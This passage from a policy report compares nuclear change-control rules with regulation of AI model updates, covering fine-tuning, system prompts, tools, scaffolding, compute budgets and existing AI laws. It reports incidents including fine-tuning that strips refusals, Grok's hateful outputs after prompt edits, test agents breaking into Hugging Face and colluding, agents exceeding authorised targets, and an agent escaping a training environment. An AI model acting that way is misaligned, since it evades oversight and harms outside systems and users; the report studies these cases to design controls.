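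The main argument against applying these rules to fine-tuning is that developers also use it to repair models, as OpenAI did in October 2025 with training on how to respond to users in distress. Seth and colleagues took the small model whose refusal rate had fallen to 14 percent and raised the rate to 68 percent by adjusting the weights, which takes seconds, and to 99 percent with further training. If a 50.59 evaluation takes a week, users spend that week with the worse model. A rule could avoid most of this delay by letting developers return to an accepted version at once, as nuclear operators may when they promptly restore a degraded part. It could also let them release an urgent safety repair before finishing the paperwork.

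Another objection is that a check applied to everything becomes a formality. The nuclear industry opposed the broad definition of "change" in 1998 partly for this reason, and a developer that fine-tunes weekly would soon copy its answers from a template.

It is hard to find a kind of fine-tuning that can safely be exempted. Small runs are not reliably harmless, as 6,000 examples were enough to cause emergent misalignment. Good intentions are not a safe basis for an exemption either, given what happened to GPT-4o. An exemption for mathematics would rest on results from only four models. Until somebody can predict the effect of a training run, the better policy is to screen in all fine-tuning and make the tests cheap and automatic. Templates are less dangerous when their numbers come from a fresh test.

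### Fine-tuning by customers and strangers

Some developers let customers fine-tune a model through a paid service. The developer still holds the weights, so it can test the result before the customer uses it, but general tests may not be enough. In one case study, Seth and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 1,035 loan decisions to advise on credit risk. Its refusal rate on general harmful requests fell by only 4 percentage points. On prompts designed to provoke unfair lending, refusals fell from 8.3 percent to zero, and the share of replies that cited characteristics such as sex or religion rose from 67 to 96 percent. These percentages are consistent with a set of only 24 prompts, so the fall in refusals may reflect just two of them, but the rise in replies citing such characteristics is larger. A developer can't be expected to write fair-lending tests for every customer, but a lender using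 the model to judge applicants can be expected to write its own.

The original developer of an open-weight model never sees the modified version. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) describes a supply chain in which organisations download other people's fine-tuned models from public sites and use them without repeating the original safety training. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) recommends that anyone who fine-tunes a model test its safety again, even if the modification seems minor, but nobody enforces this.

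The nuclear rule puts the duty on the company that runs the plant, regardless of who built the parts. Under the same rule, a hospital or bank that offers a fine-tuned model to the public would have to screen its own training. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) instead recommends that governments first rely on the original developers and voluntary guidance, watch for harm from modified models, and impose duties on modifiers only if enough harm appears. It also discusses singling out those who deliberately disable a developer's protections. A computing-power threshold, such as the EU's test of whether a modifier used more than a third of the original model's training compute, would miss the bank and almost all similar modifiers.

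Waiting for evidence spares many small firms paperwork they are poorly equipped to handle. It is a problem when the model is capable of serious harm, because a person who wants the dangerous answers won't apply for consent. Fraser and colleagues cite earlier work in which models that had refused every unsafe request refused about 1 percent after fine-tuning on harmful examples. If the invented developer published its weights, its biology claim would be worthless from the first day, whatever the test had shown, and anyone running the model could also leave out the filter and the log. The hacking claim might survive, but only if the developer had measured what the model could do after determined further training. OpenAI could replace its flattering model within days because every copy was on its own computers, but a developer can't withdraw weights it has published.

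## System prompts, tools, scaffolding and inference-time compute

A developer can also change the system prompt, tools, scaffolding or inference-time compute without changing the weights. Any of these changes can alter the model's test results, so earlier results may no longer hold. The 6 hacking tasks and 5 biology answers in the invented case are results for a complete configuration, with a particular prompt, set of tools and computing budget.

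### Two edits to Grok's instructions

On 14 May 2025, Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began writing about a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts on X, including a baseball podcast's question about a player's statistics. This went on for a few hours, according to 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?* (2025). xAI said that at about 3:15 that morning, Pacific time, somebody had made an unauthorised change to the system prompt of Grok's X account, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. According to BetaNews' *Elon Musk's xAI admits Grok AI was manipulated*, an employee made the change and bypassed the company's normal code review. The Decoder (2025) noted that xAI had given a similar explanation for an incident in February. This time, xAI promised to publish its prompts on GitHub, prevent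 staff from editing them without review, and set up a round-the-clock team to watch for bad answers.

Less than eight weeks later, Grok posted antisemitic comments and invoked Hitler. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's account. At about 11 p.m. on 7 July, an update to code "upstream" of the bot restored instructions the company had retired. The update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the account to fix it. The company did not say who, if anyone, had reviewed the update.

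xAI found the harmful lines by experiment, removing parts of the instructions and observing how the replies changed. Willison (2025) reproduces the three it identified. One described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another told it to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and the last told it to reply like a human and keep things engaging. According to xAI, these lines led the model to set aside its core values in order to be engaging, and to go along with hateful posts earlier in a conversation.

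Apart from the remark about political correctness, a reviewer would probably have read these lines as a request for livelier replies. Reading a prompt is therefore not much better than reading training data for predicting what the model will do. Outsiders had also suspected a different line. According to *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025), xAI had told Grok in its public instructions over the 4 July weekend not to "shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". Publishing a prompt helps outsiders only if the service is running the published text.

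xAI said the July fault was "independent of the underlying language model", in a statement quoted by Wccftech. That is true in the sense that nobody had changed the weights, so repeating old tests with the old prompt would have shown nothing wrong. But another model given the same three lines might have ignored them or produced something merely rude. Czopek thought Grok's training and the material it draws on had probably contributed too. The failure belonged to the combination, which is a good reason to put the whole combination in the safety basis.

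### Prompts and plant procedures

In a power station, the closest equivalent to a system prompt is a written procedure, because editing either one changes how the equipment behaves in use without changing the equipment itself. Section 50.59 covers procedures as well as equipment. An AI rule limited to weights would not have covered the changes that led to either of the 2025 Grok incidents.

Nuclear plants also control who may edit a procedure. Under the operating limits of many older American plants, staff could make a temporary change only if it kept the procedure's intent and two members of the plant's management staff approved it, at least one of them holding a senior operator's licence. The plant then had 14 days to complete the full review. In May, an xAI employee got round the company's review process and rewrote Grok's prompt alone. A rule like the nuclear one would have stopped this,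 provided the software refused any edit that lacked a second approval.

The July incident is harder to prevent this way because, by xAI's account, the staff were updating code and did not mean to change the instructions. Change control would have to cover the full text that reaches the model, however the software assembles it. A program could compare that text with the approved version and raise an alarm at any difference. Reactor crews do something similar before start-up, when they walk through the plant and check the position of each valve against a list.

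Prompts are riskier than procedures in that a model may not question a bad instruction. An experienced reactor operator would probably ask a supervisor about a strange new line in a checklist, whereas Grok followed retired instructions for 16 hours. But prompts are much easier to test. xAI identified the lines responsible within days, using experiments it could have run before the update if anyone had known the text was about to change.

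Suppose the invented developer rewords its system prompt to make answers shorter and warmer. The biology claim depends partly on the prompt, so the change could be adverse and screens in. The developer reruns the biology requests with the new wording, and if the answer rate stays clearly under the limit, the edit goes ahead that afternoon without consent. This process seems about right for most prompt edits.

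The developer could avoid even this by choosing a harder test at licensing. If it sells access to businesses, its customers write their own system prompts, so the claim has to hold under wording the developer has never seen. The developer could measure the biology answers under adversarial prompts, including one that tells the model to answer everything. If the result stays under the limit, the case also covers less adversarial prompts. Reactor engineers similarly analyse accidents under cautious assumptions, so that their conclusions still hold under ordinary variation in the plant. If the result goes over the limit, the safeguard consists largely of the prompt, and the regulator should know that before accepting the case. The developer would then have to put its own prompt under strict control and either restrict its customers' prompts or rely more on the filter.

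### What the surrounding software adds

Changes to scaffolding can affect measured ability more than most people would guess. The clearest figures come from ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple turn-based games run by the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation. Players aren't told the rules or the goal and have to work out both by trial and error. People can solve all the games.

ARC Prize tests the same model weights in two setups. In the standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The other setup, called a provider adapter, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and compacts long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work.

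| Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The figures for GPT-6 Astra come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The standard scores for the other three come from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), which summarizes the foundation's December announcement. ARC Prize's *Results*, a running list with one score per model, includes GPT-6.2's score of 100 percent, dated 17 November 2026, but not its 70.3 percent. The ranking also depends on the setup. Claude Fable 5.2 beats GPT-6.2 Astra by 11 points on the standard setup and loses by about 2 on the adapted one.

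GPT-5.6 Sol, the model before GPT-6 Astra, had scored only 7.8 percent in the official ARC-AGI-3 setup. In July OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributed much of the low score to two features that were switched off in the test, retained reasoning and compaction. In one game, where no leading model on the public leaderboard had got past the first level, GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels with both features on. Those features were already part of OpenAI's service, so a regulator that had licensed the model based on the 7.8 percent score would have had the wrong baseline before anything changed.

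The standard setup arguably hurts a model more than the adapted one helps it. The Decoder explains that the standard setup discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every action, which is a severe handicap in a game that depends on remembering what happened. A gap of 30 or 50 points need not carry over to other tasks. ARC Prize keeps the standard setup to compare companies' models on equal terms, which is a sensible aim for a leaderboard. But a safety case has to cover what the model can do as customers will use it, so the adapted figure is the relevant one. Long hacking tasks probably also reward a good memory.

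*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), by Davidson, Denain and colleagues, reviewed techniques that developers apply after a model's main training, such as tools, better prompting, scaffolding, and choosing the best of several answers. The review used published results, not new experiments, to estimate each technique's "compute-equivalent gain", the factor by which a developer would have to increase training compute to get the same improvement. Most of the techniques had gains above 5, and some had gains above 20. Some of the techniques involved fine-tuning, which does change the model's weights.

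A factor of 5 is far larger than the 10 percent margin for further training in Buhl and colleagues' sketch of a safety case. The sketch also has a margin for progress in prompting and software, and a developer would have had trouble choosing its size too. Between July and September 2026, OpenAI's best score on the foundation's list rose from 7.78 to 99.95 percent, partly because of a new model and partly because of the change of setup.

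### A sixth tool

The invented case allows the model five listed tools and requires the developer to log every call. Read literally, the claim would fail if a sixth tool were added, so the developer would have to apply for consent whether the new tool converts currencies or sends emails from the user's account.

British nuclear practice grades a modification by the worst result it could have, so it handles changes to a model's tools better than 50.59 would. A currency converter that malfunctions gives somebody a wrong price, so adding one should need little more than a record. An email tool that malfunctions, or that a model misuses, can send private documents to strangers, and nobody can recall them. Adding one probably needs consent, even if the developer expects it to work perfectly.

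A list of approved tools also gives much less protection once one of them lets the model run code. In one of ARC Prize's trials, GPT-6 Astra could run programs in an isolated environment, and it wrote its own tools for each game. For a maze with guards, it wrote a program for finding routes, then one for combat and another for moving patrols. The company had approved one tool, but by the end of the game the model was using several. ARC Prize saw no sign that Astra tried to break out of the isolated environment. But the regulator would have learned very little about what the model could do there from a licence that counted tools.

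The regulator could write the claim in terms of permissions instead. For example, the case could state that the model can read the user's files but can't delete them, spend money, contact anyone except the user, or reach the internet from code it has written. A developer could then add tools within those permissions without applying for consent, but would need consent for any tool that went outside them. Permissions also suit inspection because ordinary software enforces them.

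The new tool might also undermine the other claims. For example, a tool that looks up known software flaws stays within those permissions but might raise the number of hacking tasks the model solves from 6 to 11. The developer would have to repeat the hacking test with the tool connected, just as a reactor engineer traces the effects of a faster valve along the pipe.

### Tests that reached outside systems

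In July 2026, OpenAI agents in an internal cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated with one another and that about 700 had joined the attack. The agents seemed to be trying mainly to find out how OpenAI scored the test. In the four Anthropic cases already mentioned, a configuration error connected a hacking test to the open internet. In October, Anthropic reported further unintended actions on real websites during tests and internal use, and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

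In each of these tests, the developer ran a capable model in a configuration that differed from the public service, which is roughly what 50.59 means by a test or experiment not described in the safety analysis report. Testing hacking ability often requires removing the safeguards that apply to customers and giving the model tools that customers don't get. Rules about releases don't cover this configuration, which is probably the most dangerous one a company runs.

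A nuclear operator would have to assess such an experiment before starting it. For the OpenAI test, an assessor would naturally have asked what the agents could reach if the isolation failed, and the answer might well have met the criterion on new types of accident. It is less clear that this question would have prevented Anthropic's cases, because the testers believed there was no connection; someone would have had to check the network as well as the plan.

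Requiring consent for every capability test would be a mistake, because developers and regulators learn about dangers mostly from these tests, and a company that had to wait weeks for permission would run fewer of them. Under the nuclear definition, a developer could describe its testing arrangements once in its safety basis, including how it isolates models, what it logs and who can stop a run. It would then need permission only for tests outside that description, such as one that required live internet access.

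After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI added an alignment test that measures whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the public product's safeguards, did so 48 percent of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. That is a large improvement, though the test is modelled on one known incident. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, writes that "mission creep" is common in the later GPT-6.2 Astra and judges the model "pretty misaligned". He relies on users' experience, which is looser evidence than a test score, and he is describing a different version. Still, it would be rash to loosen permissions because one score reached zero.

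### Three ways to spend more computing

A developer can use more inference-time compute by letting the model reason longer or try again, or by running several copies at once.

Longer reasoning is the simplest change to switch on. OpenAI's models have a setting for it, and ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra on the same games at all six levels of that setting.

| Reasoning setting | Standard setup: score and total cost | Adapted setup: score and total cost |
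|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5%, $38,166 | 98.0%, $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6%, $48,090 | 98.4%, $19,285 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3%, $37,317 | 98.4%, $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

On the standard setup, raising the reasoning setting from low to maximum increased the score by 45 points, while on the adapted setup the model had almost no room to improve. Surprisingly, the total cost fell as the reasoning setting rose, probably because a model that reasons more finishes a game in fewer moves, and every move costs money. The setting therefore doesn't measure spending, and a spending cap could have blocked the weakest configuration and allowed the strongest.

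According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, scores usually level off as thinking time increases. The gains before then can still be substantial. On the older ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles, ARC Prize (2025) verified a system that ran Google's Gemini 3 Pro in a loop of proposing, checking and revising answers. The model alone had solved 31 percent of the puzzles at $0.81 per puzzle, and the loop solved 54 percent at about $30 per puzzle. If the gain was spread evenly, each tenfold increase in spending added about 15 percentage points. This estimate combines the effects of scaffolding and compute, which most real systems use together.

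Repeated attempts work best when it is easy to tell whether an attempt succeeded. If a model has a 10 percent chance of solving a task and makes ten independent attempts, its chance of succeeding at least once is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65 percent. Real attempts are not independent, because a model that misunderstands a task will often misunderstand it the same way each time, so the actual chance is usually lower. Hacking suits this approach unusually well, since an intruder knows at once whether he has got in, though defenders may notice the failures. Essays and medical diagnoses are poorly suited to it because success is harder to judge.

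Running copies of a model in parallel mainly saves time. Ten copies can make ten attempts in an hour, where one copy would need ten hours, or they can each take a different part of the job. This is convenient for a company's programming work, but in an attack on a computer system it may determine whether the defenders have time to react. A test that counts only how many tasks the model solves doesn't measure the time saved.

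### Power uprates

A reactor's power level resembles a model's compute budget. The operator can produce more electricity from the same plant by running the core at higher power, and may vary the power freely up to a maximum set in the licence, in megawatts of heat. Regularly running above that maximum requires a licence amendment, which the industry calls a power uprate. The eight criteria don't apply to this change because the maximum is part of the licence.

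The NRC treats power this strictly because so many of the analyses start from it. A reactor still produces heat after it shuts down, at first about 6 or 7 percent of its earlier power, and the emergency systems have to remove it. More power also means more steam, faster flow through the pipes and more radioactive material in the fuel. An engineer who raises the power by a tenth therefore has to revisit almost every accident in the report.

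The NRC sorts uprates into three classes:

| Class | Usual size | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement uncertainty recapture | Under 2 percent | Better instruments, so the operator knows the true power more exactly |
| Stretch | Up to about 7 percent | Mostly new instrument settings, within the plant's original design capacity |
| Extended | Up to about 20 percent | Major new equipment, such as turbines, pumps and transformers |

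The smallest class of power uprate comes from more accurate measurement. Analysts modeling a loss of cooling water used to assume that the reactor was running at 102 percent of its licensed power, in case the instruments read too low. In 2000 the NRC allowed operators with more accurate flow meters to assume a smaller error and raise the licensed power by the difference.

A regulator can approve a change without catching every problem it will cause. In late 2001 the NRC approved a power increase of nearly 18 percent at the Quad Cities plant in Illinois. Within months, the faster steam had shaken pieces loose from the steam dryer in one of the two reactors. The dryer removes moisture from the steam before it leaves the reactor vessel. It has no safety function, so the analyses covered it in less detail, but loose metal in a steam line can interfere with valves that have one.

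### From 6 hacking tasks to 14

Suppose the invented developer launches a premium service that gives the model ten times as much compute for each task. The weights, prompt and tools stay the same. On the hacking test, the model now solves 14 tasks instead of 6.

The nuclear and offshore tests all give the same answer here. The result has passed the barrier limit of 10, more than doubled, and used up far more than a tenth of the margin. The offshore argument relied on the model failing more than nine in ten long hacking tasks, and it now fails 86 in 100. The rise is unlikely to be chance if the larger budget solved the original six tasks and eight more. If the budget had no effect, each of those eight tasks would have been equally likely to change in the other direction, and all eight would change in the same direction about once in 128 times.

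The developer could try to get round this by arguing that the claim in the case still holds, since it reads "at a fixed budget" and the model still solves 6 at the old budget. The claim is true, but it no longer describes the service premium customers use, and a careless regulator could miss this. Similarly, a reactor operator could raise its power and keep citing pressures calculated at the old level. The licence should state the largest budget any customer can get, and the developer should run the capability tests at that budget or above it.

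The developer can use the two measurements to estimate how far it could raise the budget without consent. If each doubling of the budget adds the same number of solved tasks, that number is about 2.4, because a tenfold increase adds 8. The model would then reach 10 tasks at slightly over three times the original budget. A doubling would look acceptable, at 8.4 tasks, but a test of 100 tasks would still give 10 or more about a third of the time. Two points are too few to fit a curve reliably, so a real developer would measure at three or four budgets before asking for a limit.

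The NRC's three classes suggest how a regulator might divide such requests. A developer that wrote 1,000 hacking tasks instead of 100 would know its model's true rate more precisely and could fairly ask for a little more budget for that reason alone. An increase that kept the model under its limit with the existing safeguards would need a short review. The tenfold increase would need a new argument, perhaps that the developer watches premium accounts more closely, and evidence that the monitoring works.

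### Too frequent, or in users' hands

The main objection to regulating any of this is practical. Developers adjust prompts and thinking times every few days, and customers change much of the rest themselves. A business using a model through an API writes its own prompt, supplies its own tools, builds its own scaffolding and decides how many attempts to pay for. Neither regulators nor developers could rule on each of these choices.

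The objection defeats a rule that requires consent for each change, but it is much weaker against a limit. Reactor operators vary their power without asking anyone, because the NRC approved a maximum instead of a daily schedule. OpenAI changed GPT-5.2 on five dates in early 2026, and on three of them it only shortened the thinking time or restored it to an earlier level. Under a licensed maximum, none of those three would have needed an application. The mistake of 10 January would not have broken the rule, and a mistake in the other direction would have set off an alarm as soon as a user got more than the maximum.

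Limits on permissions should be the most reliable. The developer's software can refuse to connect a model to a payment system regardless of the customer's prompt. For tools that the developer runs itself, these limits are as reliable as the code that enforces them. Customers can still give the model unapproved abilities by running its output through their own programs, so the developer would have to cover this in its contracts and watch for abuse.

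Budget limits are easier to evade. Developers already track usage for billing, so they can easily cap an account. But a determined attacker can open ten accounts and run one attempt on each, because the attempts are independent. The cap is still useful because it makes misuse more expensive and gives the developer something to look for, but the safety case shouldn't assume that nobody will exceed it.

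Models also keep getting more done with a given number of tokens, the fragments of text in which developers measure usage. In ARC Prize's comparison, GPT-6 Astra finished the games it solved under both setups 3.66 times faster with the adapted setup, using 49 percent fewer tokens. A token cap set under the old setup would have allowed roughly twice as much work under the new one. A developer could fix this by measuring the model again whenever it changes its own scaffolding.

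It can't do the same for scaffolding that other people invent. Alexis Fox and colleagues won the foundation's 2026 paper prize for an approach that keeps a complete record of what the model saw and did, and lets the model search it with code. The winning solutions are open source, so anyone can use them with any model they have access to. A licensed model could therefore get better at long tasks without any change by its developer. Neither 50.59 nor the British offshore test deals clearly with this, because each is triggered by something the operator does. The Australian trigger for outdated technical knowledge fits this case better. Applied to AI, it would require a developer to regularly repeat its capability tests with the best publicly available scaffolding, and to return to the regulator if a result exceeded its limit.

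## Change triggers in AI laws and company policies

Several AI laws and company policies already contain triggers, conditions that require a developer to test a model again, report on it or seek consent. Some triggers depend on the resources used to make a change, usually computing power, and others on how the change affected the model's abilities or behaviour. Nearly all require only testing or reporting.

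### Substantial modification in the EU

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 sets strict rules for AI systems with "high-risk" uses, such as sorting job applicants or deciding who gets a loan. Before selling such a system, a provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks the system against requirements including accuracy, record-keeping and human oversight.

A "substantial modification" requires the provider to repeat the assessment. The act defines this as a change that the provider did not plan for in the first assessment and that affects compliance with the requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. Any of the five kinds of change could qualify. A recruitment company that rewrote its system prompt so that the model rejected applicants instead of summarising their CVs would probably have made a substantial modification, even though it did not train the model.

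The definition of a substantial modification resembles the offshore test in comparing a change with an earlier assessment, but it differs in who does the assessing. For most high-risk uses, the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself and repeats it after a substantial modification. An independent body takes part only for some systems, such as certain biometric systems and medical devices.

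The act also covers customers who turn a general model into a high-risk system. A bank that fine-tuned a chatbot model to judge loan applications would take on all the duties of the provider of such a system. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, until December 2027 at the latest for uses like lending.

### The one-third rule

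The AI Act separately requires providers of general-purpose models, the kind that underlie chatbots, to document their models and publish a summary of the training data. A model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to pose "systemic risk", and its provider must also test for serious dangers and reduce them.

Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a model remains the same model whatever its original provider does to it after the main pre-training run. OpenAI could therefore retrain a model every week without legally creating a new one, although its duties would continue throughout. A different company that modifies the model becomes a provider if it uses more than a third of the original training compute to do so. If the company can't find out the original figure, the cutoff is a third of a standard threshold instead.

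| Original model | Training compute (operations) | Modifier becomes a provider above |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose, compute unknown | 10^23 assumed | 3.3 × 10^22 |
| Systemic risk, compute unknown | 10^25 assumed | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| Buhl and colleagues' imaginary model | 10^26 | 3.3 × 10^25 |

Hardly any fine-tuning comes near these thresholds. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token. Suppose a company fine-tunes a model with 200 billion parameters on 6,000 examples of 500 tokens each, about as many examples as were enough to misalign GPT-4o. One pass through the data takes 3.6 × 10^18 operations. If training the original model took 10^25 operations, the threshold is more than 900,000 times what the fine-tuning used, and the company would need nearly three trillion tokens of training text to reach it.

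When it wrote the guidelines, the Commission acknowledged that few modifications would meet the criterion. The criterion is nearly useless as a test of whether a change could be dangerous, but it was meant to decide who is responsible for a model. A company that uses a third of the original compute to modify a model has more or less built its own. The rule also spares small firms a provider's paperwork, and companies that do meet the criterion have duties only for the modification itself.

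### Updating the model report

The EU code of practice has a much better trigger. A developer that has signed its safety chapter must update its model report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its justification for accepting the model's risks. The code's examples include further training after release, access to additional tools, more inference-time compute, serious incidents and advances in testing methods.

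If the developer makes such a change deliberately, it has to finish the new risk assessment and update the report before offering the changed model. It must then give the EU's AI Office the updated report within five business days. For its most capable models, it must also send an update at least every six months unless an exception applies, for example because nothing relevant has changed.

In the invented case, the premium service that raised the model's score from 6 hacking tasks to 14 would clearly trigger an update. The developer would have to explain before launch why the risk was still acceptable, but it could launch without waiting for an answer. This is roughly the British rule on material change without the requirement for acceptance.

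The AI Office can still act afterwards. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, require a provider to reduce a risk, and fine it up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But whether a developer has "reasonable grounds" depends on what it has looked for. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy when it released its flattering version of GPT-4o, so it could easily have overlooked a similar duty. Meta has declined to sign the code, so it has to show in some other way that it complies with the act.

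### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including those used in later fine-tuning. A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new model of this size or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The report covers basics such as intended uses and restrictions. A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must add a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk.

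California's legislature did not define "substantially modified", but it required large developers to explain in their published safety frameworks how they decide when a modification is big enough to need a new report. Australian offshore operators also set their own thresholds, but their regulator reads them before accepting the safety case. Nobody in California has to accept a developer's definition. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation, but a promise to report "significant" updates is so vague that it would be hard to break.

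New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 was stricter than California's SB 53 because it would have barred developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It also expressly covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the computing for the distilled model cost more than $5 million. Few laws mention distillation. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators on amendments that brought it much closer to SB 53.

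Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House body called the SI Force has also given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. Audits could do for AI what NRC inspections do for reactors if the auditors also read about the updates a developer decided not to report, since a modification wrongly judged insubstantial would appear only among those updates.

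### Three bills in Congress

Hashim and colleagues compare three federal bills, none of which Congress has passed. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models.

| Bill | What a developer would face |
|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Approval before releasing an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government testing before internal or external deployment, and binding safety standards |
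| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Outside verification, without binding federal safety standards |

The original FRONTIER Act of July 2026 relied on model cards, audits, incident reports and ongoing assessments, and its duties varied by the developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

An update would need approval under the MONITOR Act if it counted as releasing a model, but the comparison by Hashim and colleagues does not specify what counts. If every new set of weights counted, OpenAI would have needed approval to replace GPT-6 Sol with GPT-6.1 Sol a week after launching it in Codex, and for any urgent retraining to fix a fault. If only a new product name counted, a developer could avoid the law by keeping the old name. A definition based on weights would not cover changes to prompts, tools and thinking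 time.

The SAFE AI Act goes further in two ways. It covers internal deployment, so it could apply to models that a company runs only on its own computers, including some of the configurations that have caused trouble in testing. It would also let the government's AI testing centre require companies to keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities or on inputs". Twenty small updates could together exceed such a bound even if none did so alone. The eight nuclear criteria have no comparable limit, because each change gets a new allowance.

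The draft's main weakness is its timetable. The commerce secretary would almost immediately get emergency powers to halt development, but most of the other measures would take effect after 18 months. That is a long wait when OpenAI went from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2 Astra in less than a year.

### How the companies dropped their numbers

The three leading American developers began with numerical triggers in their safety policies, based on "effective compute", which adjusts the computing used for training to account for improvements in method. Doubling both the computing and the training efficiency would quadruple effective compute.

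| Company | First trigger for new capability tests | Later trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Fourfold effective compute, or three months (2023) | A model it judges significantly more capable, plus regular risk reports (2026) |
| OpenAI | Twofold effective compute, or a major algorithmic breakthrough (2023) | New frontier models, and changes that make earlier reports no longer reasonably applicable (2025) |
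| Google DeepMind | Sixfold effective compute, or three months of fine-tuning progress (2024) | Meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance (2025) |

If each year a company quadrupled its training compute and made its methods three times as efficient, its effective compute would grow twelvefold a year. The company would then meet Anthropic's trigger about every seven months, OpenAI's about every three, and Google DeepMind's about every nine.

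Anthropic revised its policy in October 2024, keeping the fourfold figure but extending the interval from three months to six. The second condition now covered six months' worth of accumulated fine-tuning and other methods of drawing out a model's capabilities. Anthropic measured these in calendar time because it had no better way to estimate their effect. A model that met either condition needed a full round of capability tests, and the results determined which safeguards it needed. Anthropic admitted at the time that it had finished one earlier set of tests three days late, a small lapse it could identify because the trigger was a date.

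Anthropic's February 2026 policy no longer uses a calendar interval or a compute multiple to trigger testing. The company now publishes risk reports every three to six months. When it releases a model it considers significantly more capable than those in the latest report, it has to explain how the new model affects the report's analysis.

OpenAI's April 2025 policy comes closest to a list of triggers. It covers new frontier models, significant changes in how customers can use an existing model, such as enabling fine-tuning or releasing the weights, and "incremental updates or distilled models with unexpectedly significant increases in capability". Google DeepMind's September 2025 policy requires a further risk assessment when a later version of a model has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better, because the reason for accepting the risk may no longer hold. Offshore change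 control uses similar reasoning.

These conditions are better targeted than the old multiples but harder to apply in time. A developer can find an unexpected gain in an incremental update only by testing that update, yet the policy requires full testing only after the gain is found. The old multiple was crude, but it required testing before anyone knew the result.

### The perplexity proposal

Discussion of a numerical limit resumed in November 2026, when OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers use perplexity to compare their models and inform shared safety standards.

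Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, based on the probability the model assigns to each token that actually comes next. If a model gives three successive tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, their product is 1/64, and the perplexity is the cube root of 64, which is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Pretraining loss, the figure researchers usually plot, is the logarithm of perplexity. Lower is better for both.

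Developers measure it after pre-training and before reinforcement learning. Pachocki published OpenAI's results going back to GPT-3.5. He suggested that developers agree on common limits and stay within them until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a stated milestone.

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, took up the idea eight days later. They want each step past a threshold to require evidence of adequate safeguards, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026). This would work a little like the power limit in a reactor licence, which an operator may raise once it has shown that the plant can safely handle the extra heat. But the NRC sets and enforces the reactor's limit, while the two executives named no first threshold, no one to check compliance and no penalty. OpenAI does have some record of stopping.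 In September, by its own account, an agent's escape from a training environment led it to suspend both training and tests of its strongest models.

Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's loss curve, but identified three drawbacks of using loss as a limit.

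Loss doesn't measure what reinforcement learning adds. The table combines comparisons from the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) and Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026).

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Score on a general capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Baseline | 127 |
| o1 | Almost the same | 142.5 |
| o3 | Roughly the same | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | Lower | 137 |

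A limit set between the two levels of loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 and let through o3, which was the more capable model.

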